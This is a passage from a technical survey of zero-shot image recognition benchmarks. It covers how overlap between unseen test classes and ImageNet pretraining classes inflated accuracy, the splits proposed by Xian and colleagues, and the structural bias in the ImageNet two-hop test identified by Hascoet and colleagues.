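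This shortcut ties a trained generator to one extractor. The generator's 2,048 outputs are coordinates in the space of ResNet-101's last pooling layer and have no meaning for GoogLeNet, whose features differ in length and arrangement. Changing the extractor means recomputing the features of every training image and retraining both networks and the classifier. The procedure itself can be used with another extractor. Xian and colleagues repeated it with GoogLeNet on CUB and raised H from 25.8% to 36.9%. With ResNet, H reached 49.7%, so the choice of extractor mattered about as much as the generator did. A generator that imitates an extractor also reproduces its weaknesses, so if ResNet gives two species nearly the same features, a faithful generator will too.

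### Arguments for and against the default

A large network is hard to train on the attribute benchmarks because they are so small. The standard split of CUB has 8,855 training images, about 59 for each seen species, and SUN has 20 images per class, whereas AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million images. Pretraining makes up for the shortage, and what remains to be learned then takes very little time to train. *Semantic Autoencoder for Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) reports training times on AwA of 1.3 seconds for its own method, 16 seconds for ESZSL and 1,312 seconds for the slowest of the four methods timed.

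The semantic autoencoder is also the clearest example of what can go wrong. It learns a single matrix W that converts image features into attributes and, turned on its side, converts attributes back into image features. Training minimises

Σ ‖θ(x) − Wᵀφ(y)‖² + λ‖Wθ(x) − φ(y)‖²

summed over the training images. The second term makes the predicted attributes match the class description, as in ordinary regression. The first requires the description to reproduce the image's features, and the paper credits its success to this requirement. The best W is the solution of a standard matrix equation. The cost of solving it grows with the cube of the feature length and does not depend on the number of images, which is one reason why training on 1,024 GoogLeNet numbers is so fast.

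The paper reports 84.7% on AwA and 61.4% on CUB, ahead of all 14 earlier methods it lists, and describes its features only as GoogLeNet's final pooling layer. Xian and colleagues learned from its authors that they had also improved the network with batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, and averaged the features of five random crops of each image. Most of the earlier results in the table came from the original publications, which used different features. A reader would naturally have attributed the whole lead to the autoencoder.

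Measuring accuracy per class instead of per image had already lowered the AwA figure to 82.0%. With ordinary ResNet-101 features on the standard split, the method scored 80.6% on AwA1 (ALE scored 78.6%) but only 33.4% on CUB (ALE scored 53.2%). These results don't isolate the effect of the improved GoogLeNet features, because the test also used a different network. The 28-point fall on CUB is also surprisingly large for a change of features, and could have other causes, such as the choice of settings.

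The paper's evidence for the reconstruction requirement is weaker than it looks. Its table lists 80.4% on AwA and 52.4% on CUB for regression from attributes to image features without the autoencoder. These figures, and those for two other datasets, are identical to the ones listed for an earlier published method, so they may not come from the improved features. *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* later tried this plain regression with ResNet-101 features on the standard splits and reported 85.5% on AwA2 and 56.0% on CUB, compared with the 80.7% and 33.4% that Xian and colleagues got from the autoencoder with the same kind of features.

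Using a common extractor prevents this confusion. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* recommends that researchers either control the choice of features or state it explicitly. Following this advice would also have exposed cases such as SynC's features for SUN, which came from a network trained on photographs of scenes rather than on ImageNet. But a ranking of methods on ResNet-101 features applies only to those features, since changing the network helps some methods and hurts others. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) adds that a suitable pretrained network may not exist for images very unlike ImageNet's, so success with ImageNet features may be weak evidence of how well zero-shot learning works on such images.

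How serious this is depends on the methods compared. *Image-free Classifier Injection for Zero-Shot Classification* (2023) describes fine-tuning the network on the seen classes as common practice. It repeated its CUB tests with a frozen ImageNet network, and its method still outperformed its competitors. Such a check can show that a ranking holds when the features change, but it can't reveal a fault common to both networks, such as one arising from the ImageNet classes on which both were first trained.

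## 2017: Unseen test classes are found in the pretraining data

In 2017, Xian and colleagues compared the unseen classes of four attribute benchmarks with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. All four benchmarks had supposedly unseen classes that the pretrained network had already learned from labelled photographs. In AwA1 and aPY, these made up more than half of the unseen classes.

| Benchmark | Unseen classes found in ImageNet-1K | Names |
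|---|---|---|
| AwA1 | 6 of 10 | chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig, hippopotamus |
| aPY | 7 of 12 | monkey, wolf, zebra, mug, building, bag, carriage |
| SUN | 6 of 72 | restaurant, supermarket, planetarium, tent, market, bridge |
| CUB | 1 of 50 | indigo bunting |

AwA2 has the same classes as AwA1, so the same six animals overlap. Some of the matches are inexact. For example, ImageNet-1K has several species of monkey and more than one type of bridge, but no class called simply "monkey" or "bridge".

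The paper's full title is *Zero-Shot Learning – The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. On their conference poster, Xian and colleagues explained that "the good" was the attention the field was getting, "the bad" was the lack of an agreed test procedure, and "the ugly" was the overlap with ImageNet.

The AwA split dates from 2009, three years before AlexNet, when researchers used hand-designed features. These had no training classes for the unseen animals to overlap with. The overlap became a problem when researchers switched to ImageNet features but kept the old list of unseen animals, which made their results easy to compare with earlier ones.

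### The proposed splits

The proposed split of each benchmark has as many unseen classes as the standard one, but none of them is in ImageNet-1K.

Six of AwA1's ten original unseen animals, including chimpanzee and giant panda, were in the pretraining data. They became seen classes, where the overlap does no harm because a zero-shot method gets labelled images of those classes anyway. At least six of the new unseen animals, which include horse, dolphin and seal, came from the 40 former training classes.

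The standard split of aPY divided the classes by photo source, with 20 seen classes from Pascal and 12 unseen classes from Yahoo. Only five of the Yahoo classes were absent from ImageNet-1K, so at least seven of the unseen classes in the new split come from Pascal. Swapping classes also changed the number of images in the seen and unseen sets.

| Benchmark | Training images, standard | Training images, proposed | Unseen-class test images, standard | Unseen-class test images, proposed |
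|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA1 | 24,295 | 19,832 | 6,180 | 5,685 |
| AwA2 | 30,337 | 23,527 | 6,985 | 7,913 |
| aPY | 12,695 | 5,932 | 2,644 | 7,924 |
| SUN | 12,900 | 10,320 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| CUB | 8,855 | 7,057 | 2,933 | 2,967 |

The proposed splits have fewer training images partly because they hold back a fifth of the images of seen classes (4,958 in AwA1) to measure accuracy on those classes. The standard splits put all of these images into training, which left none for a generalized test. This part of the reduction is unrelated to ImageNet.

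Xian and colleagues tuned a method's settings by having 13 of the 40 seen classes in AwA1 stand in for unseen ones. They made three different selections of 13, which let them check how much the results depend on the choice of classes.

The proposed splits later turned out to leak test data too, a separate problem from the overlap with ImageNet's classes. In September 2020, Xian and colleagues announced a Version 2.0. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (2021), which adopted the new version, describes the fault in the original as a "test-data-leaking bug". Xian and colleagues report on their project page that performance does not differ significantly between the two versions, so older results on the proposed splits should still be roughly comparable with newer ones.

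### Accuracy on the standard and proposed splits

In the extended comparison, written with Lampert, Xian and colleagues ran 13 methods on both sets of splits, all with the same frozen ResNet-101 features. The table shows ten of the methods and the average of all 13. Each cell gives per-class accuracy in percent, first on the standard split and then on the proposed one. GFZSL models each class as a bell-shaped cluster of image features and predicts the cluster's centre and spread from the class description. SSE represents both images and classes as mixtures of the seen classes.

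| Method | AwA1 | aPY | SUN | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 78.6 → 59.9 | 30.9 → 39.7 | 59.1 → 58.1 | 53.2 → 54.9 |
| DeViSE | 72.9 → 54.2 | 35.4 → 39.8 | 57.5 → 56.5 | 53.2 → 52.0 |
| Structured Joint Embedding | 76.7 → 65.6 | 32.0 → 32.9 | 57.1 → 53.7 | 55.3 → 53.9 |
| SynC | 72.2 → 54.0 | 39.7 → 23.9 | 59.1 → 56.3 | 54.1 → 55.6 |
| Semantic autoencoder (SAE) | 80.6 → 53.0 | 8.3 → 8.3 | 42.4 → 40.3 | 33.4 → 33.3 |
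| GFZSL | 80.5 → 68.3 | 51.3 → 38.4 | 62.9 → 60.6 | 53.0 → 49.3 |
| SSE | 68.8 → 60.1 | 31.1 → 34.0 | 54.5 → 51.5 | 43.7 → 43.9 |
| ConSE | 63.6 → 45.6 | 25.9 → 26.9 | 44.2 → 38.8 | 36.7 → 34.3 |
| Direct Attribute Prediction | 57.1 → 44.1 | 35.2 → 33.8 | 38.9 → 39.9 | 37.5 → 40.0 |
| Indirect Attribute Prediction | 48.1 → 35.9 | 22.4 → 36.6 | 17.4 → 19.4 | 27.1 → 24.0 |
| Average of all 13 | 69.8 → 53.3 | 31.4 → 32.0 | 49.9 → 48.1 | 45.3 → 44.5 |

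On AwA1, all 13 methods did worse on the proposed split, with losses from 8.7 points for SSE to 27.6 for the semantic autoencoder. Results on AwA2 were similar, with the average falling from 69.3% to 53.0%. On SUN and CUB, where few of the old unseen classes were in ImageNet-1K, the averages hardly changed. Xian and colleagues interpreted this as what one would expect if the overlap had inflated the old results.

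If ALE scored 59.9%, its average on the proposed split, on each of the four clean AwA1 classes, it would have to average about 91% on the six overlapping classes to inflate its overall accuracy to 78.6%. Per-class accuracy is the average over all ten classes, so the ten accuracies add up to 786. The clean classes contribute 239.6, which leaves 546.4 for the other six.

This calculation is only an illustration, since it assumes that the four clean animals are exactly as hard to recognise as the ten new unseen ones. If ALE scored 70% on the clean animals, it would need only 84% on the overlapping ones. The same calculation for the semantic autoencoder gives 99% on the six overlapping classes, which is hard to believe, so some of its 27.6-point fall probably has another cause.

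### Separating the overlap from the change of classes

The drop on AwA1 reflects more than leakage, because the new split also changed which animals the methods learned from and which they had to recognise. Some sets of ten animals are easier to tell apart than others, and some have closer relatives among the seen classes. With only ten unseen classes, one animal can shift the average by up to ten points.

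Xian and colleagues tested models on two sets of ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-1K, the 500 with the most images and the 500 with the fewest. SynC's hit@1 was 15.8% on the first set and 5.8% on the second, although the training classes and the number of possible answers were the same. The classes with few images tend to be the most narrowly defined, which presumably makes them harder. Xian and colleagues concluded that the kind of classes in a test matters more than their number.

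Other researchers also worried about relying on a single split. *Zero-Shot Learning posed as a Missing Data Problem* used 300 random splits as well as the usual one, because one fixed split might give unstable results on small datasets. *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning* (2018) calls evaluation on one split unreliable because of the particular relationships between classes. Its dataset comes with five splits. Each treats a different fifth of the classes as unseen, drawn evenly from every broad category, and a method's score is its average over all five.

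The smaller training sets are a less likely explanation. CUB and SUN each lost about 20% of their training images and AwA1 lost 18%, yet accuracy fell sharply only on AwA1. Training data can still matter in other ways. On the same test images, Xian and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between training on AwA1 and training on AwA2 (p = 0.007). Structured Joint Embedding scored 65.6% on AwA1 and 61.9% on AwA2 on the proposed split, and they thought this gap arose because the method ended up with different settings on the two datasets.

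Comparing the benchmarks gives a better argument for leakage. Accuracy on AwA1 fell by an average of 16.5 points. If the six-tenths of test classes that overlapped caused the whole fall, methods must have scored about 27 points higher on overlapping classes than on clean ones. An advantage of that size would predict a fall of 2.3 points on SUN, where 6 of 72 classes overlapped, and 0.5 on CUB. The actual falls were 1.9 and 0.8. The calculation is too crude for such close agreement to be expected, and falls as small as those on SUN and CUB could easily have come from the change of classes, but the results on all three benchmarks are consistent with leakage.

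On aPY, where 7 of 12 classes overlap, the same calculation predicts a fall of 16 points, but the average rose by 0.6. Nine methods improved, one stayed the same and three got worse. Indirect Attribute Prediction gained 14.2 points and ALE gained 8.8, while SynC lost 15.8 and GFZSL lost 12.9.

The overlap may still have affected results on aPY, because the two splits also differ in other ways. The proposed split has less than half as many training images and three times as many unseen-class test images. It also mixes the image sources, whereas the standard split used Pascal photographs for training and Yahoo photographs for testing. That difference in source may have made the standard split harder for reasons unrelated to the classes. Removing it could have offset the effect of removing the leaked classes, although nobody has tested this explanation.

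aPY is also a poor benchmark for measuring small effects. Xian and colleagues describe it as small and unbalanced, with classes so different in meaning that the choice of validation classes can change what a method learns. The semantic autoencoder's 8.3% on both splits is exactly what guessing among 12 classes would give. A method that learned nothing useful from the dataset can't show any effect of leakage.

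The most direct evidence comes from the standard splits themselves. Xian and colleagues found that all the methods they tested were more accurate on the overlapping unseen classes than on the others. Both groups belong to the same split, so the training classes, the network and the list of possible answers are the same for each, which avoids the change of classes that complicates comparisons between splits.

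Even so, the observation does not show how much of the advantage came from pretraining. Giant pandas and leopards may be easier to identify than most animals, whichever network supplies the features. Xian and colleagues also gave no separate accuracies for the two groups, so there is no figure to compare with the 91% in the ALE example. A cleaner test keeps the unseen classes fixed and retrains the network without them, as some later studies did.

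Experiments by Yosinski and colleagues and by Kornblith and colleagues showed that a network's features can specialise in its training classes, which is independent reason to expect some advantage on test classes that overlap with them. Neither result gives the size of the effect on AwA1, but both make it unlikely that the overlapping classes scored higher only because those animals are easy to recognise.

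The evidence supports a substantial effect on AwA1 and AwA2 and very little effect on CUB and SUN. The effect on aPY is unknown. The 16.5-point average drop is a reasonable guide to how much results on AwA1 changed when researchers adopted the new test, but a less reliable estimate of how much the leak had raised earlier methods' scores.

### The Places features

The leak could also come from a dataset other than ImageNet. While trying to reproduce published results on SUN, Xian and colleagues learned from SynC's developers that the method's SUN features came from a network trained on MIT Places, a large collection of scene photographs. SynC had scored 62.8% with these features, but it scored 59.1% with features from a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet.

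Xian and colleagues had expected the Places features to do better, because Places includes some of SUN's training and test classes. A network trained on Places would already have learned to separate some of the unseen scenes, just as an ImageNet network had learned to separate pandas from leopards.

A second explanation is that a network trained on scenes is better suited to scenes. ImageNet's labels name objects, so networks trained on it learn to pick out the object in a photograph. To tell a diner from a cafeteria, a network may need to respond to layout, furniture and lighting, and those features would also help with new scenes. This advantage would be legitimate in a zero-shot test as long as the network had not trained on the unseen scene classes.

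Both explanations predict a higher score, so the 3.7-point gain cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require removing SUN's unseen classes from Places, retraining the network and measuring how much of the gain remained. The two scores also come from different tests. Changpinyo and colleagues divided SUN's 717 classes at random into ten groups of 71 or 72 and treated each group in turn as unseen, whereas the 59.1% score comes from one fixed set of 72 unseen classes. The ImageNet pretraining data also overlapped with six of those 72 classes.

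The published SUN results had another inconsistency. Some researchers tested on only ten unseen scenes, which is much easier than choosing among 72. ESZSL's 64.3% was one such result; on the 72-class split it scored 57.3%. *Progressive Ensemble Networks for Zero-Shot Recognition* (2018) reports 86.3% with ten unseen scenes and 63.3% with 72 for the same method. Even without any leak, a reader who compared only the headline figures for SUN could therefore have thought a method was better when it had only been given an easier test.

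### Changes in the ranking of methods

The new splits also changed the ranking of the methods, which suggests that the overlap had helped some more than others. On AwA1, the ranking changed less than the size of the drop in accuracy might imply. The semantic autoencoder fell from first to ninth among the 13 methods, SSE rose from ninth to third, and no other method moved by more than two places.

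Xian and colleagues ranked the methods overall by running them with each of the three selections of validation classes and averaging their ranks across the benchmarks. In the original ten-method comparison, SynC came first on the standard splits and ALE on the proposed ones. In the extended comparison, GFZSL came first on both, while SynC dropped from second to seventh.

Xian and colleagues concluded that SynC and the semantic autoencoder do not generalize well to unseen classes. The evidence is fairly strong for the autoencoder, which lost about 27 points on both AwA1 and AwA2, was at chance on aPY, and was among the weaker methods for CUB and SUN on either split.

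The evidence on SynC is mixed. It ranked eighth on AwA1 under both splits and rose from third to first on CUB. Most of its fall in the overall ranking came from AwA2, where it dropped from fifth to ninth, and aPY, where it dropped from second to twelfth. Since aPY is the least dependable of the five benchmarks, a ranking that gives it equal weight is not a firm basis for rejecting a method.

SynC also did well on ImageNet, where none of the unseen classes are in ImageNet-1K. Its hit@1 on the two-hop test was 9.3%, the best of the ten methods that Xian and colleagues ran, compared with 7.6% for ConSE. They were cautious about this result because SynC's developers had supplied the word vectors, which might have favored SynC. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that SynC's earlier success depended mainly on leaked classes.

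The finding that methods trained by ranking classes did well on the proposed splits is more robust. On the 2017 poster, which left out GFZSL, the top three of 12 methods on those splits were all trained this way: ALE (average rank 2.4), DeViSE (3.3) and Structured Joint Embedding (3.9). ConSE and Indirect Attribute Prediction, which first assign an image to seen classes and then use those assignments to predict its unseen class, came last.

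Allowing seen classes as possible answers can change the ranking of methods even more than changing the split. GFZSL was the best method overall when only unseen classes were possible answers. When seen classes were also allowed, it classified 1.8% of unseen-class images correctly on AwA1 and none on SUN, CUB or aPY, while ALE had the highest harmonic mean on SUN, CUB and AwA1. A researcher who switched to test classes absent from the pretraining data, but still allowed only unseen classes as answers, would still have picked GFZSL.

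### How researchers adopted the new splits

Researchers quickly adopted the new splits. ISTA, which hosts AwA2, warns on the download page that some of the dataset's classes overlap with those of the ImageNet challenge. It tells researchers to use only the proposed split with pretrained features, and its table of results marks that split as "preferred".

Within months of the first paper, *A Generative Model For Zero Shot Learning Using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* used the proposed splits as its main test. It reported results on the old splits, including 85.81% on AwA1, only for completeness, and warned that these figures, "although high, are inconclusive in the strictest definition of zero-shot learning".

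Many papers reported results on both the standard splits and the new ones. Older methods had published results only on the standard splits, so dropping those would have made comparison difficult. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* and *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* reported both in 2018, and *Attribute-Induced Bias Eliminating for Transductive Zero-Shot Learning* still did in 2020.

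Results reported on both splits extend the comparison to methods outside the original 13. The method in *Progressive Ensemble Networks for Zero-Shot Recognition* scored 95.7% on AwA2 with the standard split and 74.1% with the proposed one. On CUB it scored 66.9% and 66.4%, and on SUN 63.3% and 62.9%. As before, accuracy dropped sharply where most of the old unseen classes were in the pretraining data and barely changed where few were. Because these results use the same classes as the original comparison, they do not rule out that AwA2's new unseen animals are simply harder to recognize.

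The 95.7% score on the standard split left little room for a better method to show an improvement. The score on the proposed split was lower, at 74.1%, so that split would have been the more useful test for comparing strong methods even without the overlap.

*Fairer Evaluation of Zero Shot Action Recognition in Videos*, by Huang, Delany and Mckeever, extended the criticism to systems that recognise human actions in video. These systems also usually take their features from a pretrained network.

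By the 2020s, many papers used only the proposed splits. *High-Discriminative Attribute Feature Learning for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2024) explains that it uses them because they ensure no overlap with ImageNet classes. They ensure this only for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, not for the much larger ImageNet-21K. Some models are pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and the results table in *Progressive Semantic-Visual Mutual Adaption for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2023) marks them with a symbol.

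## 2016 to 2021: Unseen ImageNet classes that are close relatives of the seen ones

The zero-shot test on the roughly 20,000 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-1K excludes the seen classes themselves, but many of its classes are their parents, children or siblings. Between 2016 and 2018, the best hit@1 on the test classes closest to ImageNet-1K rose from 10.5% to 26.6%, though it is debatable how much of that gain came from better recognition.

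### Parents, children and siblings

The tiger shark is an ImageNet-1K class. The full ImageNet collection also has a class called "shark", which counts as unseen because no ImageNet-1K class has that name. But the network has already trained on many photographs of sharks, labelled "tiger shark".

A child of a seen class may not be entirely unseen. ImageNet-1K has a vulture class, and one of its unseen child classes is the cathartids, or New World vultures. Some of the training photographs labelled "vulture" may well show cathartids, but training did not require the network to separate them from other vultures. Sibling classes are further from the seen ones. The bull shark shares a WordNet parent with the tiger shark, which is a seen class, but no correctly labelled tiger shark is a bull shark. The network's features probably suit bull sharks well, although it was not trained on that species.

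The nearest test set was supposed to contain classes within two hops of a trained class, which would include siblings. Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019), in *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*, found that all 1,589 of its classes are direct parents or children of a trained class. The "three-hop" set likewise stops at two hops. Most papers use the original names, so their "two-hop" scores cover only the parents and children of trained classes.

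A stricter rule is possible. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, removed every ancestor of an ImageNet-1K class from their list of unseen classes. "Cat" had to go, for example, because "tiger cat" is a training class. After further filters, such as a minimum of 782 images, only 5,146 of the 21,841 ImageNet classes were left. They ranked these by similarity to ImageNet-1K, using a measure that depends on how specific the shared ancestor of two classes is:

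sim(a, b) = 2 IC(m) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

Here m is the most specific class that contains both a and b, and IC(c) = −log p(c), where p(c) is the share of all classes that fall under c. If there are 20,000 classes and the parent of two shark species covers 10 of them, IC is 7.6 for the parent and 9.9 for each species, so the similarity is 15.2/19.8 = 0.77. If the most specific shared ancestor were "animal", covering 4,000 classes, the similarity would be 0.16. Each unseen class is ranked by its highest similarity to any ImageNet-1K class, and the ranking is used to form five sets of 1,000 classes at increasing distance from ImageNet-1K. Sariyildiz and colleagues train new classifiers on labelled images of these classes, so their benchmark tests the image features, not zero-shot learning.

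### Accuracy by distance and class size

In the 2017 comparison of methods, SynC had a hit@1 of 9.26% on the two-hop set, 2.29% on the three-hop set and 0.96% on all unseen classes. Changpinyo and colleagues had reported 10.5%, 2.9% and 1.4% with GoogLeNet features, measuring accuracy per image instead of per class.

Distance from the seen classes is only one reason the scores fall, because the list of possible answers also grows about thirteenfold. Relative to random guessing, the 2017 scores rise from about 140 times chance to 176 and then 195. This rise doesn't show that distance is harmless, because a system that could always narrow an image down to ten labels, including the correct one, would also improve relative to chance as the list grew. These three scores therefore can't measure the effect of distance.

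The comparison is cleaner when the possible answers stay the same. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* kept the same unseen birds in CUB and cut the number of seen species from 150 to 25, which left most unseen birds with fewer close relatives in training. The most robust method lost 19 points, or 35% of its accuracy. Part of that loss may come from having fewer training images.

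Accuracy also depends on how many images a class has. SynC scored 15.83% on the 500 largest unseen classes and 5.83% on the 500 smallest. The second figure is rough, because the smallest classes have about one image each and it represents only about 29 correct answers, but the gap is too large to be chance. Hascoet and colleagues reject the earlier explanation that small classes are more narrowly defined, because specific kinds of bird and dog tend to have many images, while the small classes include vague ones such as "ringer", "covering" and "chair of state". They think the people checking the images could not agree on what belonged in these classes, which left few images in them. If so, many of the errors on small classes reflect unclear labels.

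### Passing information along WordNet

Most methods on this test described classes by word vectors alone. *Zero-shot Recognition via Semantic Embeddings and Knowledge Graphs* (Wang, Ye and Gupta, 2018) added the WordNet hierarchy, using a graph convolutional network.

The graph network's job is to predict, for a class without images, the list of weights that the class would have in the output layer of an ImageNet network. Its graph has about 30,000 WordNet entries, linked by the is-a relation, and each entry starts with the word vector of its name. In each layer, every entry takes an average over itself and its neighbours, and a matrix shared by all entries transforms the result:

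Z = ÂXW

where X holds the current vectors, Â does the averaging and W is the learned matrix. After six layers, the output for each entry is a list of classifier weights. Training minimises the squared difference between these outputs and the real weights of the 1,000 trained classes. The outputs for the other entries then serve as classifiers for unseen classes.

In a simple example without the learned matrix, tiger shark, its parent and bull shark are three entries in a row, with starting values of 1, 0 and 0. After one round of averaging, the values are 0.50, 0.33 and 0. After two, they are 0.42, 0.28 and 0.17, so information about the tiger shark has reached the bull shark. The values are also becoming more alike, and with enough rounds all three would settle at 0.29.

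Kampffmeyer, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Propagation for Zero-Shot Learning*, argued that this smoothing removes differences a classifier needs. They used a graph network with a single hidden layer, and a second version that links each class directly to all its ancestors and descendants and learns how much weight to give classes at each distance. In the second version's final step, a class's own vector got a weight of 0.49, classes one hop away 0.32, and those two hops away 0.10. They also fine-tuned the image network on the seen classes, holding the predicted classifiers fixed.

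The table compares both studies with EXEM, the strongest earlier method. EXEM, from *Predicting Visual Exemplars of Unseen Classes for Zero-Shot Learning* (2016), predicts the average image features of an unseen class from its word vector. Each cell gives hit@1, then hit@5.

| Method | Image network | Two hops | Three hops | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXEM | GoogLeNet | 12.5%, 32.3% | 3.6%, 10.7% | 1.8%, 5.3% |
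| Six-layer graph network | GoogLeNet | 18.5%, 50.1% | 3.8%, 13.1% | 1.7%, 5.8% |
| Six-layer graph network | ResNet-50 | 19.8%, 53.2% | 4.1%, 14.2% | 1.8%, 6.3% |
| Single hidden layer | ResNet-50 | 26.2%, 60.2% | 6.0%, 18.9% | 2.8%, 9.1% |
| Direct links to all relatives | ResNet-50 | 26.6%, 60.3% | 6.3%, 19.3% | 3.0%, 9.3% |

The first graph network scored six points higher than EXEM at hit@1 on the parents and children of trained classes when both used the same image features, but it gained almost nothing on the larger sets. The later versions did better on all three sets. The direct links added very little to the simpler network. The evidence on smoothing is also modest, since accuracy on the two-hop set without fine-tuning fell only from 24.8% to 23.9% as hidden layers increased from one to three.

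The hierarchy supplied much of the useful information. Wang and colleagues tried three sets of word vectors on the two-hop test. Hit@5 ranged from 17.2% to 33.5% for a method that mapped word vectors directly to image features without a graph, and from 49.6% to 51.1% for the graph network. When they replaced the real graph with random links on another dataset, which had 88 unseen classes, hit@1 fell from 10.8% to 1.0%, about the same as guessing.

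They also considered whether the network was simply copying the classifier of a nearby trained class. On the same 88 classes, they measured the distance from each predicted classifier to the closest trained one within three hops and concluded that the predictions were quite different from their neighbours. However, this was a different dataset with classes drawn at random, so the result is little evidence about copying on the two-hop ImageNet test, where every class has a trained parent or child.

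Adding unseen classes lowered accuracy on the seen ones. The ordinary ResNet classified 75.1% of ImageNet-1K validation images correctly. When Kampffmeyer and colleagues used predicted classifiers and also allowed the two-hop classes as answers, their best version classified 54.6% correctly. Later graph methods include *Recognizing Unseen Objects via Multimodal Intensive Knowledge Graph Propagation* (2023), which attaches text descriptions and images to the entries as well as names.

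### Correct answers marked wrong, and words with two meanings

The test sets contain both general classes and their subclasses, which makes some of the scoring unfair. A cathartid is a raptor, but the test counts "raptor" as an error for a photograph from the "cathartid" class. If a system answers "cathartid" for a photograph from the "raptor" class, it may be right, but the dataset doesn't record which kind of raptor the photograph shows.

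Hascoet and colleagues counted how often answers scored as errors on the two-hop set were correct but at the wrong level of detail. A graph network with a reported accuracy of 21.8% was definitely right for 27.8% of the images and possibly right for as many as 40.4%. The effect was far larger when trained labels were also allowed as answers. The linear method ESZSL had a reported accuracy of 1.9% in that setting, but its true accuracy was between 16.0% and 41.1%. Many of the answers scored as errors were like "vulture" for a cathartid. Some of the bias toward trained labels that DeViSE and ConSE showed on this test therefore probably also came from correct answers at the wrong level of detail.

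Word vectors are another problem, because about a third of the label words appear fewer than 50 times in Wikipedia, too few for a reliable vector. Across groups of 100 classes, the correlation between word frequency and accuracy was 0.89 for the linear method and 0.74 for the graph network, which can also use the class hierarchy.

38% of ImageNet classes share a label word with another ImageNet class. "Cairn" is both a pile of stones and a breed of dog, and both classes get the same word vector. In *Supplementary Material for “On zero-shot recognition of generic objects”*, Hascoet, Takiguchi and Ariki give the example of "queen", which belongs to nine classes. To find the sense that the word vector best represents, they compare it with the vectors of each class's neighbours in WordNet. The cosine similarity is 0.23 for the ruler, whose neighbours include "aristocrat" and "female", and −0.04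 for the chess piece, whose neighbour is "chessman", so they keep the ruler and drop the chess piece. In their tests, classes that matched the main sense of their word scored much higher than the others.

### Structural bias and the trivial solution

The more serious criticism is that a system can score well without using what distinguishes the unseen classes from the seen ones. Hascoet and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on horses and television monitors and tested on zebras and laptops. It will label most zebras as horses and most laptops as monitors. Replacing "horse" with "zebra" and "monitor" with "laptop" then makes nearly every answer correct, even though the system never used stripes or keyboards.

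They did the same with ImageNet, giving every unseen class the description of its nearest trained class in WordNet, plus a little random noise to break ties. The result is a lookup table, like ConSE with T = 1, but based on the WordNet hierarchy instead of word vectors. It can distinguish New World vultures from Old World vultures only by chance, because "vulture" is the nearest trained class for both.

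This trivial solution had a hit@1 of 20.27% on the two-hop set, more than twice SynC's 9.26% and slightly above the first graph network's 19.8%. It scored 3.59% on the three-hop set and 1.53% on all classes, compared with 2.29% and 0.96% for SynC. Hascoet and colleagues concluded that it beat most existing methods by a wide margin.

Their own measurements support a narrower claim. They built the trivial solution on ESZSL. They also ran ESZSL with ordinary word vectors, and it did much better than it had in the 2017 comparison.

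| ESZSL with | Two hops | Three hops | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, 2017 comparison | 6.35% | 1.51% | 0.62% |
| Word vectors, run by Hascoet and colleagues | 14.7% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Nearest trained class (trivial solution) | 20.27% | 3.59% | 1.53% |

The trivial solution beats this stronger baseline by more than five points on parents and children of trained classes, and matches it on the two larger sets. The lookup table is therefore a serious problem for the two-hop test in particular. Even there, part of its lead comes from better side information, because it uses WordNet and the baseline does not.

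To measure how open a test is to this shortcut, Hascoet and colleagues divide each unseen class's distance to the nearest trained class by its distance to the nearest other unseen class:

r(c) = d(c, nearest trained class) / d(c, nearest other test class)

The structural ratio of a test is the average of r(c) over its classes. In the toy example, a zebra is two links from a horse and four from a laptop, so r is 0.5. A low ratio means that each unseen class has a close relative among the trained classes and few rivals. The two-hop set has a ratio of 0.55.

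Hascoet and colleagues then built many tests with different ratios, each with 100 classes so that the number of possible answers stayed constant. The trivial solution did as well as the graph network at low ratios, but its accuracy fell almost to chance as the ratio rose. The graph network and ESZSL with word vectors also got worse but stayed well above chance, so both had learned something beyond the trivial solution. At the highest ratios the graph network was hardly better than ESZSL. The researchers inferred that graph networks owe most of their success to exploiting this bias.

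### A test with fewer close relatives

Their proposed replacement test keeps ImageNet-1K as the seen classes and uses 500 unseen classes, chosen to make the structural ratio as high as possible. No test class is an ancestor or descendant of another test class or of a seen class. Labels must appear at least 500 times in Wikipedia in their main sense, and each test class has 100 images. They also removed some classes by hand, such as "engineer", which overlaps with "woman", and "vitamin D", which a system could recognise only by reading the packet. The table gives results with only the unseen classes as possible answers, where random guessing would give a hit@1 of 0.2%.

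| Method | hit@1 | hit@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial solution | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Six-layer graph network | 9.58% | 27.19% |
| ConSE | 10.65% | 25.10% |
| DeViSE | 11.15% | 29.52% |
| ESZSL | 13.54% | 32.61% |
| Graph network with direct links | 14.10% | 36.03% |

On the new test, the best graph network leads ESZSL by half a point at hit@1, down from about 12 points on the two-hop set. ConSE, which beat DeViSE on the old test, now scores slightly below it. The trivial solution fails, as expected, because the classes were selected to defeat it. More importantly, the other methods still reach about 50 to 70 times chance on these classes, where a lookup table is nearly useless.

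The new test is itself biased toward ImageNet features. To remove ambiguous photographs, Hascoet and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on labelled images of the candidate classes and kept only the photographs it classified correctly. This was likely to remove images that ImageNet features represent badly, so the scores may overstate how well those features work for new classes. It would also put a different kind of feature extractor at a disadvantage.

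### Wikipedia articles as class descriptions

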